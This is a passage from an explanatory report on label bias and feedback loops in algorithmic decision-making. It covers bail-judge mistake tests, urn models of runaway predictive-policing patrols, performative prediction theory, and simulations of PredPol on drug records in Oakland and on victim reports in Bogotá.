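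The threshold test, applied to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, estimated search thresholds of 15% for white drivers, 13% for Asian drivers, 7% for Black drivers and 6% for Hispanic drivers. In Raleigh, searches of Black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), so an outcome test would suggest bias against white drivers. The threshold test instead suggested bias against Black drivers, because their estimated threshold was 6%, compared with 9% for white drivers.

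Simoiu and colleagues give reasons to trust the threshold test in Raleigh but accept that it is hard to be sure. The test could give a wrong result if officers searched more readily at night and stopped more Black drivers then. Its result also depends on an assumption about how risk varies across departments that cannot be fully checked from the search records.

### Sorting the ways a label can fail

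Before choosing a remedy, an analyst has to work out how the labels came about. *Ground(less) Truth* offers a causal framework for this, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The diagram connects the facts available to a model, the facts only a human decision-maker saw, the decision, the outcome people care about, and the proxy in the data. The framework identifies five sources of error.

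| Source of error | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The label differs systematically from the outcome it stands for | An arrest stands for an offence |
| Intervention effects | The decision changes the outcome | Intensive care saves patients with asthma, who then look low-risk |
| Selective labels | The outcome is visible after only one of the possible decisions | A jailed defendant cannot miss court |
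| Selection bias | Past decisions leave some kinds of people over- or underrepresented | Judges rarely released people from one group, so the data contain few of them |
| Confounding | Something missing from the data affects both the decision and the outcome | A judge releases a defendant whose family will bring him to court |

Only measurement error can arise when the decision has no effect on the outcome, such as when a person or model counts objects in a photograph. All five kinds of error can occur together in bail, policing and child protection.

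The framework also separates measurement from prediction. A developer first decides how the available data represent the outcome, then trains a model to predict the resulting label. Held-out data test only the prediction. Many developers skip the measurement step and so implicitly assume that the label and the intended outcome are the same. *Ground(less) Truth* found this assumption in five published methods for combining human and machine decisions.

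The Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues proposed while working on a child welfare tool, exposes such assumptions. The developer imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and asks what worries would remain. Those worries are probably about the label itself, so predicting it more accurately would not remove them.

### What restores an answer

Four methods can help to separate the errors. Each adds information or an assumption that the record lacks.

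If police searched one in every hundred stopped drivers at random, the success rate for each group would estimate how often that group carries contraband, regardless of what officers believed or wanted. Tax agencies do something similar with random audits. Random sampling assumes that everyone selected is checked and that the check works equally well for each group. Random searches also burden innocent people, and a court could hardly release defendants at random without regard to danger.

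A less drastic option is to randomise the advice and leave the decision to a person. D'Amour explains a design by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which judges receive an AI recommendation in some cases but not others. Suppose judges release 60 of 100 defendants without the advice, of whom 12 miss court, and 70 of 100 with it, of whom 14 miss court. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the advice led to 10 more releases, 2 of which ended in a missed court date. This calculation doesn't require knowing what the defendants who stayed in jail would have done, but it does assume that a defendant's behaviour depends on whether he was released, not on how the judge reached the decision or on what happened to other defendants.

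The same trial can give only a range for an AI system that decides alone, because the system might release people whom the judges jailed. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar result for comparisons of algorithms' accuracy and fairness. The data give only a range without further assumptions, but they give an exact answer if, among people with the same recorded facts, release was unrelated to how they would behave, and if every kind of person had some chance of release.

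A second measure of the outcome, taken from a different source, may reveal errors in the label, as direct measures of health did for the algorithm that predicted medical costs. *Ground(less) Truth* recommends training a model on one proxy and testing it on others. A child welfare model trained to predict foster care placements, for example, could be checked against hospital admissions. The second measure must not share the errors of the first. If the same officers' suspicions lead to both arrests and entries on a gang list, agreement between the two is little evidence that either is accurate. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* notes that purely observational data cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. It suggests running experiments, using other health outcomes or examining a subset of the records more closely.

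**Quasi-random assignment to decision-makers.** Many courts allocate cases by rota, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The strict judge in the earlier example released 60 of 100 people, and 12 missed court. Suppose a lenient colleague with the same kind of cases releases 90 of 100, and 27 miss court. If all 100 were released, between 27 and 37 would miss court, depending on how many of the 10 jailed by the lenient judge would have done so. The earlier range was 12 to 52. Subtracting the 12 who missed court after the strict judge released them leaves between 15 and 25 of the 40 people that judge jailed who would have missed court.

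This assumes that the rota gives judges similar cases and that a defendant's behaviour after release doesn't depend on which judge released him. An analyst could get a single figure by extending the trend. The lenient judge's 30 extra releases led to 15 extra absences, so releasing the last 10 people might add 5 more and bring the total to 32. This also requires assuming that the trend continues among people whom even the lenient judge would not release.

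*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) uses the assignment of New York judges to estimate the average risk of misconduct among white and Black defendants. It attributes two-thirds of the gap in release rates to the disparate impact of the release decisions. The method measures this impact regardless of its source, so the estimate does not show whether judges were mistaken or had a biased aim.

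An analyst with no other evidence can state how large the error in the label might be and check whether the conclusion holds across that range. In the bail example, if she assumes jailed defendants are between one and two times as likely to miss court as released ones, the rate for all 100 defendants is between 20% and 28%. The method is only as good as the limits she chooses. If 20 of the jailed defendants would have missed court, the true rate is 32%, which is outside her range.

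An analyst can also work out bounds by starting from the conclusion. If records show 8 burglars per 100 men in one neighbourhood and 4 in another, the difference disappears if police are twice as likely to record a burglar in the first. A reader can then judge whether such a gap in recording is plausible.

Random samples and quasi-random assignment deal with outcomes that are missing because of someone's decision, but they don't correct a label that is a poor proxy, such as rearrest.

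### Testing New York's bail judges

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022) combines quasi-random assignment with an assumption about what judges want. He asks whether a judge's decisions could be the best way to pursue some goal, given accurate beliefs and anything the judge may have learned in the courtroom.

Rambachan's first result resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. If every fact about a defendant may affect what the judge wants, the judge's decisions can generally be explained without errors in predicting risk, because the judge could have a different goal for each kind of defendant. The decisions can also be explained without such errors if the missing outcomes could take any value, because the judge might have had perfect private knowledge of who would abscond. A test for these errors therefore needs limits on the missing outcomes and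 a decision about which facts may affect the judge's goal. For example, an analyst might allow the judge to be harsher towards one race but assume that a defendant's past missed court dates matter only as evidence of risk. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and Rambachan suggests that the law or social norms can justify it.

Under these conditions, a mistake shows up as a misranking. A judge with accurate beliefs should release people below some level of risk and jail people above it. Whatever that level is, the kinds of defendant the judge releases should not miss court more often than the kinds the judge jails would have. In the example above, at most 25 of the 40 people jailed by the strict judge (62.5%) would have missed court. Suppose the same judge also releases 50 people with longer records, and 35 of them (70%) miss court. Private knowledge cannot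 explain that difference, and the judge could have had fewer absences with the same number of people in jail by jailing more people with longer records and fewer from the first group.

New York City suits the test because judges there are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear. Rambachan examined the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, each with at least 5,000. Grouping defendants by the recorded facts would leave only a few people in most groups, so he trained a model on defendants released by other judges and used it to sort people into ten levels of predicted risk. He then used differences in leniency between judges to set limits on what the missing outcomes could be.

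| Facts allowed to affect the judge's goal | Share of the 25 judges found to make systematic mistakes |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Race | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 32% |

These shares are lower bounds and have been corrected for testing many judges at once. Without the correction, they are 48% to 56%. The smallest share, 20%, represents five judges. Rambachan's published version (2024) also gives at least 20%. Judges who passed the test may still have made mistakes that it could not detect.

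The largest misrankings all involved defendants with very high or very low predicted risk. Where the data were informative, these judges behaved as if the difference between the two extremes were smaller than it was, which points to mistaken beliefs. A preference for or against defendants of a particular race and age could not explain the pattern, because the test allowed for any such preference.

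In an earlier study of New York, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) compared the judges as a group with an algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026) describes how they used the random assignment of cases to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. Rambachan points out that such a pooled comparison can show that judges make mistakes only if we assume that they all have the same goals and the same private information. His own test treats each judge separately.

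The diagnosis affects which decisions a court should automate. Rambachan simulated an algorithm that replaced the mistaken judges only for defendants with very high or very low predicted risk. It did at least as well as the judges however he weighed unnecessary detention against missed court dates, and up to 20% better on a worst-case measure of social welfare. Replacing the same judges in every case could make the outcome up to 25% worse for some weightings, probably because the judges knew useful things about defendants between those extremes that were not in the data.

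A missed court date is also an unusually good label, since the court sees who turns up. Rambachan found similar results when he counted rearrests as well, but rearrest is less reliable evidence that a judge made a mistake. A judge who rightly gave less weight to arrests from a heavily policed neighbourhood would predict offending better but rearrest worse, and the test could count that as an error.

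## Mathematical models of feedback between predictions and records

Patrol records can change in response to a model, whereas a judge's old decisions stay the same whatever an analyst later concludes from them. If a police force uses predictions to decide where to send officers, the officers will find crimes in those places, and the force will train the next version of the model on what they found. This feedback loop can turn a small difference in the records into a large one. Researchers have used mathematical models to work out when this happens, how far it goes and what would stop it.

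### An urn for two neighbourhoods

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, describe the loop with an urn, a container of coloured balls. A force has one officer and two areas, A and B. Each red ball stands for a recorded incident in A and each black ball for one in B. Every day has three steps:

1. The force draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back.
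2. The officer patrols the area of that colour.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, the force adds another ball of the same colour.

Ensign and colleagues assume that the chance of discovering a crime on a visit equals the true crime rate, which is λ_A in area A and λ_B in area B. They want each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

Suppose that the rates are equal and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first discovery is equally likely to come from either area. If it comes from A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the next discovery comes from A with probability 2/3. After two discoveries, the urn is equally likely to hold three red balls and one black, two of each, or one red and three black. After 100 discoveries, A is as likely to have had all 100 as to have had exactly 50. Although both areas have the same amount of crime, A's long-run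 share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%.

If the urn starts with n_r red and n_b black balls, A's long-run share is a random draw from the distribution Beta(n_r, n_b), whose density at x is proportional to

x^(n_r − 1) × (1 − x)^(n_b − 1)

Ensign and colleagues take this result from Renlund's *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation* (2010), which traces the basic urn to a 1923 model of contagious disease. The crime rate does not appear in the formula and affects only how quickly the urn fills.

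The starting records affect the long-run split of patrols. In the two neighbourhoods, equal numbers of young men commit burglary, but the police have recorded 8 burglars in one and 4 in the other. If the urn starts with 8 red and 4 black balls, the first neighbourhood's long-run share of patrols averages 67%, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. If it starts with 800 and 400, the average is the same but the standard deviation is only 1.4 points, so a longer history with the same bias makes that bias almost certain to last.

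When crime rates differ, the busier area takes everything. The next ball to enter the urn is red with probability

n_r λ_A / (n_r λ_A + n_b λ_B)

where n_r and n_b are now the current numbers of balls. If x is the red share, a general formula of Renlund's implies that x changes on average in proportion to

−(λ_B − λ_A) × x(1 − x)

With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, this is −0.01x(1 − x), which is negative for every x between 0 and 1. A's share therefore drifts down wherever it starts, and all patrols end up in B with probability 1, even though A has 48% of the crime.

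The shares can approach that limit very slowly. Once both lists are long, A's list grows roughly as B's list raised to the power λ_A/λ_B. If the lists start equal and the rates are 10% and 11%, A's share falls to 10% only when B's list reaches about 31 billion times its starting size (9 to the power 11). With rates of 10% and 20%, B's list needs to reach only 81 times its starting size. The theorem therefore matters most in practice when the rates are far apart, or when the force deletes old entries, which gives each new entry more effect on the shares.

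### Adding crimes that residents report

Police records also contain reported incidents, which can come from either area wherever the patrol is. Ensign and colleagues give discovered and reported incidents the weights w_d and w_r, which add up to 1. Discovery rates are d_A and d_B, and reporting rates are r_A and r_B. A day's patrol in A adds, on average, w_d d_A + w_r r_A red balls and w_r r_B black ones. A day in B adds w_r r_A red balls and w_d d_B + w_r r_B black ones. A's share of patrols then settles at the value of x between 0 and 1 that solves

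w_d(d_B − d_A)x² − [w_d(d_B − d_A) + w_r(r_A + r_B)]x + w_r r_A = 0

Suppose that the weights are equal, and that the rates of both discovery and reporting are 0.10 in A and 0.20 in B. The equation becomes 0.05x² − 0.20x + 0.05 = 0, or

x² − 4x + 1 = 0

The solution is x = 2 − √3, or about 0.268. The quieter area gets 26.8% of patrols, although it has 33.3% of the crime. At that split, the urn gains about 0.063 red and 0.173 black balls a day. Red balls make up 26.8% of the balls added, so the split no longer changes.

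The same equation gives A's share for other weights and rates:

| | Rates of 10% and 11% | Rates of 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Quieter area's share of crime | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Its share of patrols, equal weights | 46.4% | 26.8% |
| Its share of patrols, discovered incidents weighted nine to one | 37.6% | 8.9% |
| Its share of patrols, discovered incidents only | 0% | 0% |

Residents' reports stop the runaway feedback because they keep arriving from an area that the officer has stopped visiting, but they don't remove the distortion. The distortion is small when the areas have similar crime rates or when discovered incidents carry little weight, but as Ensign and colleagues point out, predictions are most useful to a force when the areas differ. Reports also help least with offences that residents seldom report, such as drug possession.

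### A repair for the loop, and the error it leaves

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a larger share of the incidents discovered in areas where patrols were more likely to be sent. After each discovery, the force draws a second ball and adds a new ball only if the second ball's colour differs from the first's. If A has a share x of the balls, the chance of adding a red ball on a given day is x × λ_A × (1 − x), and the chance of adding a black one is (1 − x) × λ_B × x. Both contain x(1 − x), so red and black balls are added in the ratio λ_A to λ_B whatever the current split.

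Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10% and A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols. Officers discover 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The force discards 90% of the discoveries in A and 10% of those in B, which leaves 9 from each. It could instead keep all 100 and divide each area's count by its share of patrols, which gives 100 for each area (90/0.9 and 10/0.1). Survey statisticians use the same weighting, called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, when some people are more likely than others to enter a sample. When the records also contain reports, Ensign and colleagues filter only the discovered incidents and count reports from the unvisited area at full weight.

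They tested the repair on data that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for an earlier simulation of drug policing in Oakland. The area with the most records had 609 past incidents, and a randomly chosen area had 7. Survey-based estimates of drug use were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, so the first area should have received 61% of patrols. They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 days each, in which every ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after each round. When the urn was updated only with discovered incidents, it ended up sending every patrol to the first area. Adding reported incidents with equal weight brought the split closer to 61%, but not all the way. With the repair, the split appeared to converge to the correct figure both with and without reported incidents.

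The researchers then applied the repair to PredPol, a commercial system that assumes each crime temporarily raises the chance of others nearby. In 300 year-long simulations, they retrained it each simulated day on the previous 180 days of incidents. Without the repair, PredPol's split between areas varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right figure, even with many reported incidents. With the repair, the split fluctuated noisily around the right figure. The repair changed only PredPol's input data, so a police force could use it without access to the program's code.

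The repair does not correct for differences in how easily officers discover crime. These simulations could not reveal this important weakness because their officers discovered crime at its true rate. Suppose that drug dealing is equally common in both areas, but people in A deal on the street and people in B deal indoors. An officer records a crime on 16% of visits to A and 8% of visits to B. Without the repair, all patrols would end up in A. With it, A would get 67% of patrols (16/24), although it has only 50% of the crime.

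The number of incidents discovered in an area is the number of visits times the crime rate times the chance that a visiting officer records a given crime. The repair corrects for the number of visits but not for the chance of recording, so it recovers the discovery rate rather than the crime rate. This removes the feedback loop but leaves the target error. The target error also remains if officers tend to arrest people in one area and warn them in the other. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if discovery and reporting do not follow the true crime rate. Even so, sending 67% of patrols to A is closer to its share of crime than sending all of them.

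### When predictions change what they predict

Feedback also occurs outside policing. A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default likelier. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions "performative" when they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. In their framework, θ stands for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the data that appear once people use that model, and ℓ for the loss, the penalty for a bad prediction. They define two properties:

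- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that it produces itself. If θ_S is stable, it minimises the average of ℓ(θ) over D(θ_S).
- A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower average loss when each is judged on the data that it would produce. It minimises the average of ℓ(θ) over D(θ).

A model is stable if retraining it on the data its use produces gives the same model. In the urn model with equal crime rates, every split of patrols is stable, because if 90% of patrols go to area A, 90% of all discoveries are made there.

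Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. In a version with patrols, 60% of visits to A and 40% of visits to B would produce a record without any model. For each point by which the model's prediction exceeds 50%, officers try a little harder, and the percentage of visits that produce a record rises by 0.2 points. For each point below 50%, they try a little less hard, and the percentage falls by 0.2 points. A model trained on the original records predicts 60% for A. Using it raises the actual percentage to 62%, which the next model then predicts. The model after that predicts 62.4%, and with further retraining the prediction settles at 62.5%.

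The model that predicts 62.5% is stable, and its prediction matches its records exactly. The performatively optimal model predicts 66.7%, although only 63.3% of visits then produce a record. It is optimal only in the sense that it has the lowest average squared error on the records, at 0.2333 against 0.2344 for the stable model. Its error is lower because its more extreme prediction makes the records more lopsided and so easier to predict. If the true crime rate is 50% in both areas, the stable model's prediction for A is 12.5 points too high and the optimal model's is 16.7 points too high.

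The theory also gives a condition for retraining to converge. It uses three numbers:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning the most that their distribution can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters.
- β limits how strongly the slope of the loss, which guides training, responds to a change in the data.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point.

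One round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, that factor is below 1, so retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. In the patrol example, each round cuts the distance to the stable model to a fifth of what it was.

If the condition fails, retraining can cycle between predictions without settling. Suppose that a force patrols an area whenever the predicted risk is at least 50%, that a patrol prevents all crime there, and that crime is certain without one. If the model predicts crime, the force sends a patrol and records no crime. After retraining on that record, the model predicts no crime, the patrol leaves, and crime returns, so no single prediction is stable. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can also fail if the loss is not sharply curved or not smooth, even when the data respond only weakly to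 the model.

### Why a stable model can still do harm

Stability depends only on how well a model fits the data it helped to create. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, compare a stable model to someone in an online echo chamber, who hears their own views confirmed but doesn't know how those views would fare elsewhere. They prove that the only stable model can have the highest performative loss of any available model. In their example, this happens when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Retraining is guaranteed to converge in that range, so a developer who kept retraining would steadily approach the model with the highest loss.

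Calibrated predictions can be useless when they affect outcomes. A model is calibrated if, for example, crime occurs on 30% of the occasions when it gives a risk of 30%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a developer can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however they affect outcomes, if the predictions can be partly random. The paper also gives an example where such predictions are useless. In it, an outcome's probability is always one percentage point closer to 50% than the prediction. The calibrated solution alternates at random between 50% and a figure just above it, which gives an average squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible in this case. Always predicting 0% would give an error of 0.01.

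van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe how this could hurt patients. A hospital gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and it stops treating those with poor prospects. Suppose that survival under treatment is 60% for slow-growing tumours and 40% for fast-growing ones, but that only the fast-growing tumours respond to radiotherapy. Under the new policy, patients with slow-growing tumours still have the treatment that does nothing for them. Survival among the others falls to, say, 20%.

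The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better, because the gap between the groups has widened from 20 points to 40. A hospital that monitored only this kind of accuracy would count the model as a success. Every death is recorded correctly, so better records would not reveal the problem. The researchers also prove that, in a simple setting where a hospital previously treated everybody or nobody, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes. A fall in accuracy can therefore be a good sign, for example when doctors prevent the heart attacks that a model predicted.

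### What repeated retraining learns

Since 2025, researchers have studied what happens when feedback is strong or the data are incomplete. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining can fail as soon as εβ/γ reaches 1. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) states that beyond that point, a single stable model may not exist, and finding one can be as hard as a class of problems with no known efficient general method.

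Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more hopeful about strong feedback. He assumes that the average outcome for people or places with features x is

s(x) + β × prediction

where β is now the strength of the feedback and s(x) is a "stable signal" that does not depend on the model. If β is between −1 and 1, repeated retraining converges to s(x)/(1 − β). For larger positive values, a developer can add a penalty on large predictions, or rescale the predictions after each round, and still recover the ranking that s(x) gives. Hardt's example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch. Even if the platform's own display ranking accounts for 90% of clicks and the quality of the videos for only 10%, retraining eventually ranks the videos by quality. The ranking survives, but the absolute numbers do not.

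This is less reassuring for enforcement records, because the stable signal includes any recording habit that doesn't depend on the model. In the two areas with equal drug dealing, for example, the stable signal might be the discovery rates of 16% and 8%. With β = 0.5 in both areas, retraining converges to predictions of 32% and 16%, which preserves the false two-to-one ratio. If feedback is weaker in the second area, with β = 0.2, the predictions converge to 32% and 10%, and the ratio grows to more than three to one. Hardt allows for such differences and notes that the final predictions then need not be proportional to the stable signal.

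He applies the same reasoning to language models that learn partly from text written by earlier models. If 10% of each new training set is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and the human text shrinks by a tenth in each round and is about a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. A small supply of fresh data is enough to keep the model from drifting away, but the model converges to whatever the fresh data contain, including their errors.

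Missing outcomes can mislead retraining even when predictions don't affect anyone's behaviour. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example, put here in terms of a lender whose applicants would all repay. Nine in ten applicants have a feature x of −1, and the rest have x = 1. The model has one parameter θ, which must lie between 0 and some maximum, and the lender approves anyone whose score θx is at least 0. If the data included everyone's repayments, the best available choice would be θ = 0, which gives all applicants the same score and a loan. But a lender that starts with any positive θ lends only to the one in ten with x = 1. They all repay, so retraining pushes θ to its maximum. The other 90% then get the lowest possible score, and because they receive no loans, the data never includes repayments that would correct it.

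Valdrighi and colleagues propose assuming the worst about rejected applicants, within limits on how likely they are to repay. They prove that this keeps the retrained models within a bounded distance of the model that full data would give, and that the bound tightens as the lender observes more outcomes or narrows the limits. In a simulated lending market, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every applicant's outcome. Like the ranges for jailed defendants, the method depends on limits that the observed cases cannot fully justify.

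A model can also affect the people in its data differently from everyone else. In the worst case considered in *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026), people in the sample behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. The developer would see the predictions come true and have no sign that they fail elsewhere. The paper describes a basic trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning about it from the results.

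### One patrol, constant crime and no deterrence

When crime rates are equal, the urn model's long-run split is random because the model has only one patrol. If a force divided many officers between the areas in proportion to the records, chance would matter less, but the split would stay near its starting point instead of moving towards 50:50. If crime rates were unequal, the area with more crime would still gain a larger share of officers at every step. In a simulation of Baltimore in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), police also started out fairly evenly spread and became more concentrated.

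Allocating every patrol by the records matters more. Suppose the force instead chose the area for one patrol in five by tossing a coin. With equal crime rates, A's share of the records, x, would settle at 50%, the solution of x = 0.1 + 0.8x, whatever the starting records were. A few patrols allocated without the predictions can therefore remove the influence of the starting records, but they would not correct a difference in discovery rates.

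Such patrols are even more useful when crime changes over time. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2024) models an inspector who learns about violations only by inspecting, while the underlying risk switches between high and low. If she follows the data but considers only the immediate benefit of each inspection, she stops inspecting when a place looks safe and fails to notice when it becomes dangerous again. In the long run she does no better than an inspector who ignores the data. To benefit from the data, she has to keep inspecting some of the time just to learn.

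Che and colleagues mention New York's search for illegally divided homes. After the city began using data to choose which buildings to inspect, the share of inspections that led to an order to vacate rose from 13% to more than 70%. That is a large improvement in the use of inspectors' time, but the figure covers only inspected buildings, so it doesn't measure how many dangerous homes the predictions missed.

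In the same model, an inspector's wish to learn can also deter offenders, because they expect her to inspect more than the immediate risk justifies. This deterrent effect disappears if offenders see the same data she does and can tell when she is likely to inspect.

*Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response* (Hao, Mily and colleagues, 2026) includes deterrence, which the urn model leaves out. Burglars move towards attractive targets, police move towards recent burglaries, and police presence makes burglary less likely. The police receive accurate burglary counts, but late. Long enough delays can make burglary rise and fall in cycles, with hotspots that move, split and merge. Getting the data sooner did more to steady crime in the model than having more police. Because patrols here push the local count down, when in the urn they can only push it up, a police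 force could not assume that its own feedback loop would run away.

Deterrence also makes the records harder to interpret. A low crime count in a heavily patrolled area may mean that the area is safe or that the patrols are preventing crime, just as intensive care hid the asthmatics' risk. A model trained on the count could lead the police to withdraw patrols that were working. The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose would not prevent this, because it adjusts for how often officers visited but not for the crimes their visits prevented.

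## Simulations and field trials of predictive policing

Whether a real feedback loop runs away depends on facts such as how much more crime officers record when they patrol an area more often, how many victims call the police, and how much crime the patrols prevent. The mathematical models use assumed values for these. To study the question, some researchers have run prediction software on real or realistic records, and others have compared what happened with and without the software's predictions.

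Most of this work concerns PredPol, which divides a city into small squares and ranks them by predicted risk. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, give its formula for the rate of crime in square n at time t:

λ_n(t) = μ_n + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

Here μ_n is the square's baseline rate, and the sum covers the crimes recorded there at earlier times t_i. Each crime raises the predicted rate by θω, and the increase fades over time. If ω is 0.1 per day, about half of the increase is gone after a week. The formula treats discovered and reported incidents alike, so the type of target error in the predictions depends on which records the user chooses.

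### Drug records in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. To check the result against data that did not come from the police, they estimated how many people in each square used drugs. They based the estimate on a 2011 national health survey and a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matched the city's demographics.

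In 2010, police made about 200 times as many drug arrests in the areas around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes, as elsewhere. Survey-based estimates, however, showed drug use spread across the city roughly in line with population.

The algorithm then chose squares for extra patrols on each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about equal across the groups. This is a target error, because better forecasts of the drug records would have sent officers to mostly the same places.

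That first run assumed that extra patrols do not change the number of crimes recorded. In a second run, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent officers, and fed the additions back into it. The gap between the predicted crime rate in the targeted squares and the rate elsewhere then widened. The 20% was an assumption, so this run shows how the algorithm responds to such an increase but not how large the increase would be in Oakland.

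Lum answered several objections to the study in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. One was that people do not always take drugs where they live. Lum replied that home addresses are a reasonable stand-in for where drugs are used, because about 65% of the incidents were for possession and most drug use happens indoors, often in private homes. Another objection was that the study used arrests, whereas PredPol is trained on crime reports, but the Oakland data also included reports of drug crime that led to no arrest.

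The most serious objection to Lum and Isaac's Oakland study was that PredPol does not predict drug crime. They chose drugs because a survey offered an independent measure, and they meant to make a general point about unadjusted police data. That point still holds, but the size of the distortion they found in Oakland may not carry over to burglary or car theft, which police mostly hear about from victims. Brantingham and colleagues argue that any loop in such data would draw patrols towards places where people call for help.

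### When victims supply the records

PredPol has said that it uses neither arrests nor drug offences, and the makers of HunchLab, a rival product, gave a similar defence. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested whether relying on victims' reports removes the bias.

The study used a survey by the chamber of commerce of Bogotá, Colombia, which asked about 10,000 people in the city's 19 urban districts whether they had suffered a crime in the first half of 2014 and whether they had told the police. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of respondents had been victims, and 13% to 33% of victims had reported the crime.

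The researchers simulated six years of crime to match each district's victimisation rate. They made a second dataset by keeping each crime with a probability equal to the district's reporting rate. They trained one PredPol-style model on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones. For each of 189 days, each model picked the 50 one-kilometre squares in the city with the highest predicted risk. The simulated crimes followed the same kind of equations as the models, which kept the capability error small. The model trained on all the crimes chose about the right number of squares in every district.

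In Usaquén, where only 13% of victims report crimes, the model trained on reports predicted a fifth as many hot spots as there were. In Kennedy, where 28% report, it predicted 126% of the true number, or about three squares too many each day. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% report, needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model would select it. A much simpler model, which took a weighted average of each square's past crime, made similar mistakes.

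Dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate to correct for underreporting brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but often put them in the wrong squares. Suppose a square in Usaquén has ten crimes. At a reporting rate of 13%, there is a 25% chance that the police hear of none of them (0.87 to the power 10), and dividing zero by 0.13 still gives zero. If the police hear of three of the ten crimes in a neighbouring square, the correction raises that count to 23. Fixing this would require a reporting rate for every square, and therefore separate surveys in hundreds of small areas. Victim surveys also usually record where people live, which may not be where they were robbed.

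Low reporting had no simple relationship to wealth. Reporting rates were below average both in Usaquén, one of Bogotá's richest districts, and in Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums and a rate of 17%. The model sent too many patrols to some middle-class districts and some working-class ones.

US evidence is also mixed. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that analysed PredPol's actual predictions in 38 cities and counties, notes that white people and those on middle or high incomes are less likely to report crimes than Black, Latino and poor people. Reports would then overstate the share of crime in poorer areas even if officers had no influence on the records. But Akpinar and colleagues also cite research finding that calls to the Milwaukee police fell, particularly in Black neighbourhoods, after the public learned that officers had beaten an unarmed Black man. A police force therefore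 can't assume that differences in reporting between groups are stable, or infer their direction from another city's data.

*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes looking for such gaps by comparing each area's crime records with those of similar areas. The method needs no data from outside the records, but without such data it can't estimate how much crime is missing, so an odd pattern is only a reason to investigate.

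### Is the model or the data to blame?

In the Bogotá simulation, the error came from the data. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues argue in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing algorithms* (2022) that a model can create a biased feedback loop even from unbiased data. To test PredPol on crime that doesn't cluster as its formula assumes, they scattered simulated crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 squares.

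In the main version, each crime had a 30% chance of entering the records. The chance was higher in squares where the model predicted more crime, because Chapman and colleagues assumed more police would go there and find more. The feedback loop was visible by day 10. By day 48 the squares had split into a heavily recorded group and a lightly recorded one, although crime was still spread evenly.

This confirms that a loop can start from chance alone, as it does in the urn model when crime rates are equal. It doesn't show that the predictive model was the cause. In a smaller test, Chapman and colleagues removed the records that police generated, and the predictive model correctly treated the crimes as random background. The squares also stayed similar when patrols added only a little to the records. A run on sparser data, based on police figures for Hackney in London, produced less self-reinforcement,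 but it had too few crimes for the researchers to conclude much about bias.

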